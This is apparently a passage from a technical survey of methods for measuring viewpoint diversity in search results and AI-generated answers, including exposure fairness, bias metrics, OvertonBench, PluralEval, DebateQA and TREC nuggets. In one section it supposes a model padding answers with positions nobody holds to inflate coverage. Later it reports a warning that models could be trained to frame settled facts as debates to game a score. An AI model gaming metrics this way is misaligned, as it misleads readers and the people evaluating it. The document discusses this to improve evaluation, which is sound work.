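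*Evaluating Diversified Search Results Using Per-Intent Graded Relevance* found that the D♯ family of measures had several advantages over α-nDCG and the intent-aware measures. In *A Comparative Analysis of Cascade Measures for Novelty and Diversity*, Soboroff, Clarke and colleagues (2011) advised evaluators to keep reporting a variety of measures. For viewpoints, coverage at a few ranks is the easiest measure to explain, and α-nDCG is a useful addition because it also reflects repetition.

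### Comparing exposure with a target

None of these measures shows how much attention each viewpoint gets. Singh and Joachims (2018) observed in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* that ranking turns small differences in relevance into large differences in attention. In their example, a site ranks six job applicants. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. If attention at rank *k* is proportional to 1/log(1 + *k*), the men receive 64% of it and the women 36%.

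The same calculation gives each viewpoint's share of exposure in the zoo list. The evaluator adds up the attention at the ranks where a viewpoint appears and divides that sum by the total attention for all ten ranks.

| Viewpoint | Share of exposure | Share of the public | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 53% | 40% | 20% |
| V2 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| V3 | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| V4 | 7% | 10% | 20% |
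| V5 | 0% | 5% | 20% |

About 13% of the exposure would have to move to match the public's views, and 38% to give each viewpoint an equal share. The ranking is therefore fairly close to public opinion. V1 has four of the ten pages, which matches its 40% share of the public, but it gets more than 40% of the exposure because three of those pages are in the top four.

These shares depend on the assumed discount. V1 would have 65% of the exposure if attention fell in proportion to 1/*k*, and 40% if readers gave every page equal attention. The logarithmic curve is a convention. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the true value of the discount at each position as the fraction of users who examine the item there, and lists ways to measure it, including eye-tracking and experiments that swap results.

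Singh and Joachims compare *average* exposure per item. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, describes their three possible standards. Demographic parity requires the same average exposure for each group. The disparate treatment rule, despite its name, requires each group's average exposure to be proportional to its average usefulness to searchers. The disparate impact rule concerns the clicks each group receives.

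Average exposure makes sense for job applicants, who each need a chance to be seen, but it can mislead when the groups are viewpoints. Suppose a list has nine V1 pages and one V4 page, at rank 4. The V4 page has an exposure of 0.43 and the V1 pages average 0.46, so the list comes close to demographic parity even though V1 gets 91% of the attention. The absence of V5 would not count against the list either, since a viewpoint with no pages has no average. Using each viewpoint's share of total exposure avoids both problems, provided the target comes from the reference set and not from the pages in the list.

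Even with totals, one list of ten can't give five viewpoints equal exposure, because each would need 20% and the top page alone has 22%. Singh and Joachims address this with probabilistic rankings, in which the engine draws from several orders so that exposure evens out on average. They describe concurrent work by Biega and colleagues (2018) with a similar aim, which generates a series of rankings in which each item's accumulated attention becomes proportional to its relevance.

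This is a good solution for job applicants, because an applicant benefits from being first half the time. It does less for someone who searches once. If half of searchers saw only pages supporting zoos and the other half saw only pages opposing them, exposure would be balanced, but no reader would see both sides. Distributional pluralism has the same weakness for a person who asks one question.

This weakness comes from the measure's purpose. Singh and Joachims distinguish diversity, which serves the searcher, from fairness, which gives rights to the items being ranked. It is unclear whether a viewpoint has a claim to attention apart from the reader's interest in hearing it. Someone who thinks a view's supporters deserve access to an audience, one of Singh and Joachims's examples, has reason to measure exposure across many searches. The share of exposure within a single list is more informative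 about what one reader can learn.

### Checking the top of the list against the rest

Draws and colleagues, who introduced the zoo question, applied a different idea of fairness to viewpoints. Their standard is *statistical parity*, which holds if a page's viewpoint has no influence on its rank. They can't look inside the engine, so they compare the mix of viewpoints in the top *i* pages with the mix in the whole list, for every *i* from 1 to the length of the list *N*. If pages opposing zoos make up 30% of the list, they should also make up roughly 30% of the top ten, the top 20 and so on. All four measures have the same form:

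$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F(i)}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

*F(i)* is the gap between the top *i* pages and the whole list, and *Z* rescales the result so that 0 means no bias. The measures calculate the gap differently. Three of them require the evaluator to pick one viewpoint, or group of viewpoints, as "protected".

- **nDD** (normalized discounted difference) subtracts the protected share of the whole list from the protected share of the top *i*, ignoring the sign.
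- **nDR** (normalized discounted ratio) does the same with the ratio of protected pages to other pages.
- **nDKL** uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the mix in the top *i* and *Q* is the mix in the whole list.
- **nDJS** uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares *P* and *Q* with their midpoint. It never exceeds 1, so it is easy to rescale for any number of viewpoints, and no viewpoint has to be singled out.

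Suppose an evaluator protects V3 and V4, which are both critical of zoos as they are. They have three of the ten pages, at ranks 5, 8 and 9, so their share is 0% in the top four and 30% overall, and nDD is 0.48. The maximum score of 1 occurs only when all three critical pages come first. A list that put all three last would score 0.60, so 0.48 is much closer to the worst possible treatment of the critics than it seems on a scale that runs to 1.

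Draws and colleagues found the same asymmetry on a larger scale in a simulation. They made three sets of 700 viewpoint labels, one with 100 labels at each of the seven stances and two with fewer opposing labels. They then drew 1,000 random rankings at each of 21 levels of bias, from total preference for the protected side to total preference for the other. The level of bias set how strongly a label's stance affected its chance of being picked early.

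All four measures were lowest without bias and rose as bias increased. nDD rose fastest at first, which makes it the best at detecting mild bias. nDKL stayed flat for longer and then rose steeply, so it distinguishes better between severe cases. When the ranking pushed the protected side as far down as possible, nDD averaged between 0.55 and 0.85 and nDKL between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the number of protected labels. nDR reached only 0.19 to 0.24, but nDR went above 1, its supposed maximum, when the ranking pushed the protected side up instead.

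They advise against using nDR. They recommend nDD if the bias is mild or the protected group is small, and nDKL if the bias is severe and the two groups are similar in size. But this requires an evaluator to guess how biased the list is before choosing a metric. Reporting both nDD and nDKL avoids the guess and the temptation to pick whichever gives the more striking result.

nDJS is the only one of the four they tested on more than two categories, and its values are not comparable with the others. It averaged 0.18 to 0.21 when the ranking put one of the seven stances ahead of the rest, and 0.07 to 0.09 when it put that stance behind them. (The paper's discussion has these two cases the wrong way round, going by its own sampling weights.) A score of 0.2, which sounds small, can therefore mean an extreme bias.

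The zoo list also has an nDJS of 0.20. A list of ten V1 pages has a perfect nDJS of 0, because its first page, first five pages and whole list all have the same mix of viewpoints. Any other list with a single viewpoint gets the same score. The next table compares three lists: the original, the same pages in the order that maximizes NDCG-IA, and ten V1 pages. The α-nDCG scores assume a pool with enough pages for all five viewpoints.

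| Measure | Zoo list | Same pages, V1 first | Ten V1 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at rank 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coverage at rank 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| α-nDCG, α = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| NDCG-IA, weighted by prevalence | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| V1's share of exposure | 53% | 56% | 100% |
| nDJS (0 is best) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 |

The flaw matters less when the list is long. If an engine has retrieved 700 pages with a reasonable spread of views, comparing its first page of results with the full set is a sensible way to test whether the ranking favors one side. With only ten pages, the comparison doesn't measure bias in which pages the engine selected, and that could be much of the total bias.

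### A fixed ideal

In 2023, Draws and colleagues introduced *normalized discounted viewpoint bias* (nDVB), which compares the top results with an ideal fixed in advance instead of with the whole list. It uses the stance scale and the seven logics of evaluation, and averages three scores. Each score is calculated for the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, with the same logarithmic discount.

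*Polarity bias* is the average stance divided by 3, so it is 0 if the two sides cancel out. *Stance bias* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the stances in the top *k* and a uniform distribution with one seventh at each stance. A list made up only of −3 and +3 pages would have no polarity bias but considerable stance bias. *Logic bias* makes the same comparison for the seven logics, separately within each stance, and averages the results. The combined score is

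$$\text{nDVB} = \pm\frac{\alpha\,|\text{polarity}| + \beta\,\text{stance} + \gamma\,\text{logic}}{\alpha+\beta+\gamma}$$

The sign shows whether the list leans for or against. Draws and colleagues weighted the three parts equally. If the ten V1 pages all had a stance of +2 and only the ecological logic, their polarity bias would be 0.67 and the other two scores would be 1. Their nDVB would then be 0.89, close to the maximum, whereas their nDJS indicated no bias.

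Draws and colleagues tried the measure on real search results. For each of three topics (atheism, intellectual property rights and school uniforms), they chose five queries, three neutral and two worded towards one side. In December 2021 they collected the top 50 results for each query from two popular search engines, which gave 30 lists. Six experts labelled the 973 distinct pages. On a trial batch, their agreement was 0.90 for stance and between 0.36 and 0.86 for the logics, far better than the agreement on tweets. These figures were measured after the experts had discussed and revised their labels.

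The bias scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.53 in absolute value. In the paper's table of results, 24 of the 30 lists leaned towards supporting the topic and six leaned against it. Neutral queries often returned lists as biased as those from slanted queries. Queries that asked for criticism didn't reliably return it. For example, "why intellectual property rights don't work" returned results that leaned in favor of those rights on both engines.

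The sign of an nDVB score can be misleading because a tiny difference in polarity can decide it, even when nearly all of the score comes from uneven stances and logics. This happened for "atheism vs theism", where one engine scored −0.32 and the other +0.32. Both lists were nearly balanced between the two sides, with polarity bias of only −0.07 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Anyone using the measure should report polarity, stance and logic bias separately.

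Results near the top were more biased. The average size of nDVB was 0.47 for the first ten results and 0.33 for all 50. Part of that difference arises because a single page can't represent seven stances, so the top few ranks always score badly against a uniform ideal. Comparing different orders at the same depth is fairer. When Draws and colleagues re-ranked each list of 50 to spread out stances and then logics within each stance, the score for the first ten fell from 0.47 to 0.35. Choosing from all the pages they had collected on the topic lowered it to 0.29. Most of the improvement could therefore be achieved by reordering pages the engine had already returned.

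Re-ranking by simple for, neutral and against labels reduced the nDVB of the first ten results only to 0.42. This is weaker evidence for detailed labels than it seems, because the more detailed method optimized the same labels used to calculate nDVB.

The fixed ideal corrects the fault in the earlier measures, but the evaluator has to justify that ideal. Draws and colleagues warn that equal representation could do harm on questions with a scientifically correct answer, such as many in health. Their score also leaves out relevance, so a list of pages of little relevance would score well if it had a perfect spread of stances.

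### How often retrieval finds every perspective

In the case study, experts had to read nearly a thousand pages to cover three topics. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, automated the labelling and tested retrieval on about 2,400 of the 3,208 questions in their benchmark, BERDS. The questions come from opinion surveys, the debate site Kialo and a collection of opposing arguments. Each question has 2.3 reference perspectives on average, usually one in favor and one against. Most of these only state a stance, without the reasons that would make them separate viewpoints.

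The main score, MRecall@5, counts a question as a success only if the top five passages, of 100 words each, contain every perspective in the reference set. The zoo list would score 0 on such a test no matter how many pages were counted, because it lacks V5. This strictness is reasonable with two perspectives, where missing one means missing a side, but it would be uninformative with ten.

The best system succeeded on 39.5% of questions. It paired NV-Embed-v2, a large model that matches texts by meaning, with Sphere, a collection of 906 million web passages. About two thirds of the passages it returned contained a perspective from the reference set, so most were relevant, but the passages returned for a question often all took the same side. The same model succeeded on 17.9% of questions with Wikipedia and 35.4% with passages from the top 100 Google results. The Google figure is weak evidence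 about Google's own ranking, because the model selected the five passages.

The collections usually contained the missing perspectives. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from several weaker retrieval systems, the pool contained every perspective for 89% of questions with Sphere, 81% with Google's pages and 63% with Wikipedia. So for the two web collections, the main problem was choosing the top five passages. Similarly, reordering accounted for most of the improvement in Draws and colleagues' case study.

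Chen and Choi tried two remedies. The first, maximal marginal relevance, re-ranks the passages by picking, at each step, one that is similar to the question but unlike the passages already picked. It raised MRecall in four of the eight combinations of retrieval system and collection they tested, but lowered the share of passages with a relevant perspective in all eight. The largest gain in percentage points was from 30.6% to 33.6%, for Contriever, an older system, on the Sphere collection. In the second, GPT-4 wrote out several perspectives and the retrieval system searched for each one in turn. This raised MRecall in six of the eight combinations, including from 30.6% to 33.7% for Contriever on Sphere.

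Neither remedy brought Contriever up to the level NV-Embed-v2 reached without them, and Chen and Choi didn't try them on NV-Embed-v2 because of the computation required. They suggest that re-ranking gained so little because passages can differ in meaning without differing in perspective. An article on elephants and one on penguins are dissimilar, but both might support V1. In *Uncovering the Bigger Picture*, Tang, Shi and colleagues group the sentences of news articles by meaning before re-ranking, but sentences can also differ in meaning without differing in perspective. Draws and colleagues re-ranked results using expert viewpoint labels, which a search engine would not have.

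A language model decided whether each passage contained a perspective. It agreed with human labels 87.6% of the time, but 83% of the labels were "no", so always answering "no" would have been nearly as accurate. On F1, which gives credit only for finding perspectives that are present, the model scored 62 and a second human scored 66. The percentages for individual systems are therefore approximate.

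When the five passages covered only one side, it was more often the side supporting the proposition in the question. When Chen and Choi replaced the question with a statement of one perspective, every system they tested returned more passages that agreed with the statement. Similarity matching probably explains both results, since a passage in favor of a proposition tends to share its wording. It may also partly explain why the 30 lists from commercial search engines leaned toward support. However, Draws and colleagues found more supporting pages on all three topics, which could reflect what people publish.

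## Scoring a single generated answer

An evaluator can label each page in a ranked list, but a generated answer is continuous text that has to be divided up before it can be labelled. The zoo answer, for example, has 120 words on V1, 60 on V2, 40 on V3 and 30 on a view outside the reference set. Getting these counts and turning them into scores takes four steps, and a decision at any step can change the result.

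### From text to scores

The first step is to split the answer into claims. The invented sentence "Zoos breed endangered species and teach children about wildlife, but many animals suffer in captivity" contains three, one each for V1, V2 and V3. An evaluator who gave each sentence one label would miss two. It also helps to record what each claim supports, since a critic of zoos may mention their breeding programmes only as a concession.

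Next, the evaluator matches the claims to the reference set. A claim should match a viewpoint if it presents that viewpoint as one that people hold. Many researchers instead ask whether the text *entails* the viewpoint, meaning that anyone who accepts the text must also accept the viewpoint. Taken literally, that test is too strict for answers that report a debate. "Critics argue that captivity harms animals" tells the reader about V3, but it does not entail that captivity harms animals. Some claims will match nothing. A few of these are background, such as the date the first zoo opened, and the evaluator can ignore them. Others express a view that isn't in the reference set, like the 30 words in the zoo answer.

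The third step is to set a threshold for how much an answer must say about a viewpoint to cover it. A bare statement that some people want zoos closed gives no reason, so it shouldn't count as either V3 or V5. If the 40 words on V3 said no more than that, the answer would cover two viewpoints instead of three. The evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing any scores, because evaluators can easily be generous to a system they expect to do well.

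The last step is arithmetic. If *W* is the reference set and *A* is the set of viewpoints in the answer, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|A \cap W|}{|A|}$$

The zoo answer's coverage is 0.6, or 0.85 weighted by prevalence, as before. Three of the four viewpoints it expresses belong to the set, so its validity is 0.75. V1 gets 48% of the words, V2 24%, V3 16% and the unlisted view 12%.

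The shares of text are worth reporting because coverage and validity don't measure emphasis. V1 gets three times as many words as V3, but each counts as one viewpoint covered. Cutting V3 to a single clause would change neither score, as long as the clause still gave the reason.

### Why coverage needs validity

An answer can reach full coverage by listing every position anyone might take. Suppose a model adds V4 and V5 to the zoo answer, along with ten positions that nobody holds. The table compares this longer answer with two others. F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and validity, so it is high only if both are high.

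| Answer | Coverage | Validity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The zoo answer | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The zoo answer plus V4, V5 and ten positions nobody holds | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| V1 only | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| V1 to V5 and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The padded answer ties with the ideal one if only coverage is scored. A reader would have trouble telling its five real positions from the eleven others, and might conclude that opinion is far more scattered than it is. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a response can be diverse while including viewpoints the relevant population doesn't support. Validity alone doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer that gives only V1 gets a perfect score.

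Validity depends on how the evaluator counts viewpoints. If the zoo answer stated V1 in four different ways and the evaluator counted each separately, its validity would rise from 0.75 to 0.86, so the evaluator should merge paraphrases before counting. Validity can also be low because the reference set is missing a viewpoint. If the unlisted view turned out to be a reasonable sixth viewpoint, adding it to the set would raise the answer's validity to 1 and its coverage to 0.67.

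Neither score penalizes an answer that gives each of the five viewpoints only one sentence. A length limit makes this problem worse because it leaves less room to explain each viewpoint, but without a limit, longer answers have an advantage. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark that compares model-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments from the public, tested length as a possible confounder because longer comments contain more claims and so have more chances to match. An evaluator comparing two systems should at least report the length of their answers.

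### Asking the people who hold each view

The threshold is the hardest of these decisions to make from the text alone, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues let the people who hold each view decide. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on US politics (such as tariffs and the death penalty) and 45 on values and everyday life (such as whether soulmates are real). The 1,208 participants matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. For each of three questions, each participant wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements and read eight models' answers. They rated each answer from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", which produced 28,992 ratings.

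An answer covers a viewpoint if the participants who hold that viewpoint give the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over all questions.

This rule is stricter than the definition behind it, which requires only that a majority of the people who hold a viewpoint feel represented. If six people gave ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1, two thirds of them would feel fully represented, but the average would be 3.83, so the viewpoint would not count. A viewpoint can't count if fewer than half the group feel represented, because an average of 4 is possible only if at least half give a 4 or a 5.

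The groups reflect real differences of opinion, but they overlap. Participants approved of 85% of the statements written by others in their own group and 49% of those from outside it. Some groups were also tiny. The roughly 60 participants per question formed an average of 9.6 groups on political questions and 7.1 on the others. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3 covered one of six viewpoints (a coverage of 0.17), but that viewpoint's group contained only one participant, or 1.7% of the total.

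Group size matters because a small group can reach an average of 4 by luck. Suppose ratings of an answer average 3.6, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and 60% of people give it a 4 or a 5. A group of one would then pass 60% of the time, but a group of 36 would pass only about 3% of the time, because its average would nearly always be close to 3.6. Large groups are therefore less likely to count as covered, even if the answer represents their members just as well. This may be part of why models often failed to cover the most popular viewpoint. Larger groups gave slightly higher average ratings than smaller ones, which suggests that the answers didn't represent them any worse.

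### What the ratings showed

Averaged over all 60 questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. The figures below are adjusted for the difficulty of each question.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted by prevalence | Political questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
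| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

All eight models scored above 0.169, the baseline for covering exactly one viewpoint per question, but they left the supporters of most viewpoints unsatisfied. Pooling all eight raised the score only to 0.687. When viewpoints were weighted by prevalence, only DeepSeek V3 beat 0.524, the baseline for covering just the largest group.

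The evidence that models differ from one another is weaker than the evidence that scores are low overall. On the unweighted score for all questions, only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. The ranking of models also depends on the topic. DeepSeek V3 came first on everyday questions and last on political ones.

Scores averaged 0.28 on political questions and 0.43 on the rest. Poole-Dayan and colleagues attribute the gap to political questions having more viewpoints. That is probably just part of the explanation, because the number of viewpoints was only weakly correlated with coverage across questions (−0.17). People may also be harder to satisfy on subjects like immigration than on soulmates.

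To check whether the cut-off of 4 affected the ranking, the researchers tried lower ones, down to 3.6. Over all 60 questions, the typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, which means that about five of the 28 pairs of models swapped places. The top three stayed the same. A lower cut-off can only raise the scores, so an average of 0.39 shouldn't be read as the share of viewpoints the answers mention.

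On gun control, the clearest case, o4-mini scored 0.33, or about 0.66 weighted by prevalence, as in the earlier example. The other seven models all scored 0. The question names both sides, so those seven answers probably did mention several viewpoints, but in a way that didn't satisfy the people who hold them.

All eight models came out between December 2024 and April 2025. The researchers later added three more and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would have rated the new models' answers to the 15 political questions. Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 0.348. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, scored 0.327 and 0.188. Predicted scores for the original eight models ranged from 0.197 to 0.329 and differed from the human scores by up to 0.10, so the three new scores don't show a clear improvement. All eleven models are well behind those people use in late 2026, so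 their scores are better evidence about the method than about current assistants.

### Matching answers to opinions from Reddit

A study like this is expensive to repeat for every new model. PluralEval, a framework that Mundada and colleagues built from Reddit threads, replaces the raters with a judge model. Software splits the comments in a thread into single opinions, groups equivalent opinions and summarizes each group. The judge model then decides whether an answer entails each summary. The results are precision, recall and F1, which correspond to validity, coverage and the combination of the two in the zoo table. Mundada and colleagues used these scores mainly to study how answers change when the user reveals an opinion.

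Mundada and colleagues checked the matching on 100 pairs of answers and opinions, and the judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge accepted an opinion that was on the same subject but subtly different. If the judge had called half the pairs matches and nearly all its errors were of this kind, people would have rejected up to 20 of its 50 matches. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is lenient with all of them. That would be true only if every model's answers were equally easy to match loosely, and leniency probably favors long or vague answers.

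One experiment counted the viewpoints that a model covered across several answers to the same question. A peer reviewer objected that people normally receive one answer, so the average coverage of a single answer would be more realistic. For example, if there were five viewpoints on zoos, and one answer about zoos covered V1, V2 and V3 while another covered V1, V4 and V5, their combined coverage would be 1, but each reader would see only 0.6. Combining answers is a reasonable way to find out what a model can say, but it overstates what one person reads.

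Another reviewer asked for evidence that people see answers with higher PluralEval scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know every viewpoint in the crowd to judge coverage. That is a fair objection to asking people about pluralism in general, but OvertonBench avoids the problem by asking participants only about their own view and having the evaluator add up the results.

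### Predicting partial answers

*DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require a yes-or-no decision about each viewpoint. Each of its 2,941 questions comes with several *partial answers*, each arguing at length for one point of view. GPT-4 wrote these by extracting points of view from three to five web pages on trusted domains, such as .edu and .gov, and expanding each into an explanation. Three human annotators then checked the results.

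The main score, Perspective Diversity, measures how easily a small language model can reproduce each partial answer after reading the answer being tested. The test uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. For partial answers PA₁ to PAₙ and a tested answer *A*, the formula is

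$$\text{P.D.} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{PPL}(\text{PA}_i \mid A, \text{“Please restate.”})$$

If the zoo answer explained V3 well, a partial answer about the harm of captivity would be easy to predict and have low perplexity, so lower scores are better. The published scores appear to be averages over the partial answers, although the formula uses a sum. Perplexity is at least 1 and questions have more than three partial answers on average, so some of the reported scores are too low to be sums.

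Of the 12 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, GPT-4o did best, at 3.07, and the smallest, Qwen2 0.5B, did worst, at 6.56. GPT-4o's answers averaged 434 tokens (words or parts of words) and Qwen2 0.5B's averaged 72. Ranking all the models from longest to shortest answers gives almost the same order as ranking them by Perspective Diversity, and no model moves by more than one place. Longer answers may contain more perspectives, and the score had a correlation of 0.83 with people's own rankings of answers. But people may favor long answers too, and a longer text also gives the small model more vocabulary to predict from.

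The score also depends on how the prompt is worded. In the main test, the prompt gave no hint that the question was debatable, which is closer to how people use chatbots. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini that the question was debatable and asked for a detailed response, its score improved from 3.91 to 2.09. That improvement is larger than the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in the main test, so scores from different prompts aren't comparable.

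Perspective Diversity doesn't directly penalize unsupported views, and its single average doesn't show which viewpoints are missing. It also counts duplicate partial answers separately. For example, on the question of whether birth order influences personality, one partial answer is that it has no lasting effect on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, and another is that it doesn't affect four of those five. An answer that explains this position well gets credit for it twice.

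Xu, Qi and colleagues also report Dispute Awareness, the share of answers that acknowledge the question is debatable. As scored by the stricter of the two judge models, 11 of the 12 models did so in at least 79% of their answers. Acknowledging disagreement is evidently much easier than explaining the differing views. The researchers warn that a developer could exploit this score by training a model to present settled facts as open debates, and that readers may assume all the perspectives in a list are equally valid.

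### Checking for required facts

Researchers who test retrieval-augmented generation usually want to know whether an answer contains the necessary facts. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test their systems on shared tasks, assessors score answers against *nuggets*, short statements of information that a good answer should contain. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the current procedure. Several language models extract nuggets from relevant documents and label each one "vital" or "okay", and in some versions human assessors edit the list. Answers are limited to 400 words.

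A person or a model then decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) gives the prompt for the automatic version, in which the model labels up to ten nuggets at a time. The table shows five nuggets for a request about the effects of sports on society, with the labels for one answer.

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
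| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | Vital | Fully |
| International events foster national pride | Vital | Partly |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Partly |
| Sports build social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Fully |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise | Okay | No |

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) defines several ways to combine such labels. With half credit for partial matches, the answer scores 0.60 on all five nuggets and 0.67 on the three vital ones. If all five are scored but vital nuggets count twice as much as the others, it scores 0.63. The 2025 track uses the strictest version, which counts only vital nuggets that the answer contains in full. This gives the same answer 0.33, half its score on vital nuggets when partial matches earn credit.

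Nuggets suit facts better than viewpoints. An answer could include the first nugget by stating that athletes' pay is controversial, without explaining either side. The score would not change if the answer then argued for one side. Upadhyay and colleagues also report how many subtopics of the request an answer covers, but those are aspects, not viewpoints. An evaluator could adapt the method by writing each viewpoint in the reference set, with its reason, as a vital nugget. The strict version of the score would then equal coverage with all viewpoints weighted equally.

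The track separately tests whether the document cited for each sentence supports that sentence. This test doesn't measure validity, because a sentence that promotes a fringe view passes if it cites a page that promotes the same view. The two are easy to confuse because one of the test's scores is called precision.

| Method | Reference set | How a viewpoint or fact counts | Penalty for views outside the set |
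|---|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | Groups of participants who voted alike | Average rating of 4 or more from the group | None |
| PluralEval | Groups of opinions from Reddit | Judge model finds it in the answer | Lower precision |
| DebateQA | Partial answers from trusted websites | No cut-off; a small model's perplexity | None |
| TREC nuggets | Facts from retrieved documents | Vital fact stated in full | None |

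PluralEval is the only one of the four with a built-in measure of validity. An answer that represented every group and then added several positions nobody holds would get full marks on OvertonBench, unless the additions led raters to score it lower.

### When a covered viewpoint is poorly represented

An answer may mention a viewpoint only to reject it. A lenient matcher would count V3 as covered by "Some people find zoos cruel, but modern enclosures meet animals' needs", even though the sentence dismisses the objection. The shares of text don't help much, since the text about a viewpoint may be criticism of it.

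*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) shows that coverage can be high when an answer only has to mention a viewpoint. It adapts the OvertonScore to medical cases with two possible decisions, checking whether a model's explanation discusses values that favor each. Average coverage was 0.86, even though every response ended by recommending one decision. That is reasonable in medicine, where someone has to choose a treatment, but it would be a poor standard for an answer about whether zoos should exist. The 0.86 can't be compared directly with OvertonBench's 0.39, since covering two options is much easier than covering eight or nine viewpoints, but part of the difference probably comes from checking for mentions instead of using supporters' ratings.

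Dismissals are difficult to detect automatically. *PerSpectra* found that current models misclassify concessive structures, in which a writer grants a point before arguing against it. One precaution is to have the judge label each match as endorsed, reported neutrally or rejected, and to report coverage with and without the rejected viewpoints.

An answer can also describe a viewpoint in terms its supporters wouldn't accept. If it attributes V3 to "people who are sentimental about animals", it conveys the stance and a reason of sorts, but someone who considers captivity unjust wouldn't recognize the argument as theirs. The kind of reason matters as much as the tone. In *DOCKET*, 60% of the claims in model-written comments were about procedure and only 0.8% drew on experience, while 16% of the claims in comments from people were about procedure. A worker's account of being injured and a lawyer's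 argument about an agency's authority might support the same change to a regulation, and a matcher that looks only at the position would treat them as interchangeable.

Ratings from the people who hold a view can reveal both problems, but it is difficult to separate feeling represented from being agreed with. Suppose an answer gives each of the five zoo viewpoints a fair hearing in a fifth of the text. Each viewpoint's supporters might reasonably rate it 3, because it also presents four views they reject. Its coverage would then be 0 by ratings but 1 by text matching. An answer that argued only for V1 might get a 5 from V1's supporters and so score 0.2 by ratings, higher than the even-handed answer. How often this happens is unknown, but the seven zeros on gun control are what one would expect if it does.

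The two methods can also give different results because of differences in detail. A person might want to close roadside zoos but keep the large accredited ones. An answer that explained V3 clearly would match the summary of that person's group but miss their actual position. Conversely, an answer that expressed sympathy for everyone who cares about animals might please many readers without giving any of their reasons, so a careful matcher would count nothing.

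It seems best to run a text matcher on every system's answers and have supporters of each viewpoint rate a sample of them. If the matcher doesn't find a viewpoint and its supporters give low ratings, the answer has probably left it out. If the matcher finds the viewpoint but the ratings are low, the evaluator should read the passage to see whether it dismisses or misdescribes the view, or whether supporters wanted more agreement. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone building a text matcher can test it on answers that supporters of each view have already rated.

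## Testing the models that do the scoring

In most studies, the text matcher is a judge model, a language model that classifies each viewpoint as present or absent in an answer. Judge models are cheap enough to run on thousands of answers, but they make mistakes, and even a modest error rate can change a coverage score.

### How false matches inflate coverage

Suppose a judge finds every viewpoint that is present but also reports 10% of absent viewpoints as present. The zoo answer covers V1, V2 and V3, so the judge can falsely report V4, V5 or both. It gives the correct score of 0.6 in 81% of cases, 0.8 in 18% and 1.0 in 1%, for an average of 0.64.

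*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula, which comes from epidemiology. If *C* is the true coverage, *h* the share of present viewpoints that the judge finds, and *f* the share of absent viewpoints that it falsely matches, then

$$\text{scored coverage} = hC + f(1-C)$$

| True coverage | Scored coverage (*h* = 1, *f* = 0.1) | Share of the score that is false |
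|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 2% |

False matches raise scores most for answers with the lowest coverage, so they make systems look more alike than they are. They can also put systems in the wrong order if the false-match rate differs between them. A system with a true coverage of 0.45 and a false-match rate of 5% would score 0.48, while one with a true coverage of 0.40 and a rate of 15% would score 0.49.

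The 10% false-match rate applies to a whole answer. If the judge compares each claim with each viewpoint separately, the chance of a false match grows with the number of claims. AI Overviews average about thirteen claims, and with a 10% chance of a false match on each, the judge would credit an absent viewpoint 75% of the time (assuming the errors are independent). The zoo answer would then score about 0.9 on average. Keeping the rate at 10% for the whole answer requires a rate of about 0.8% per claim.

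### Checking a judge against people

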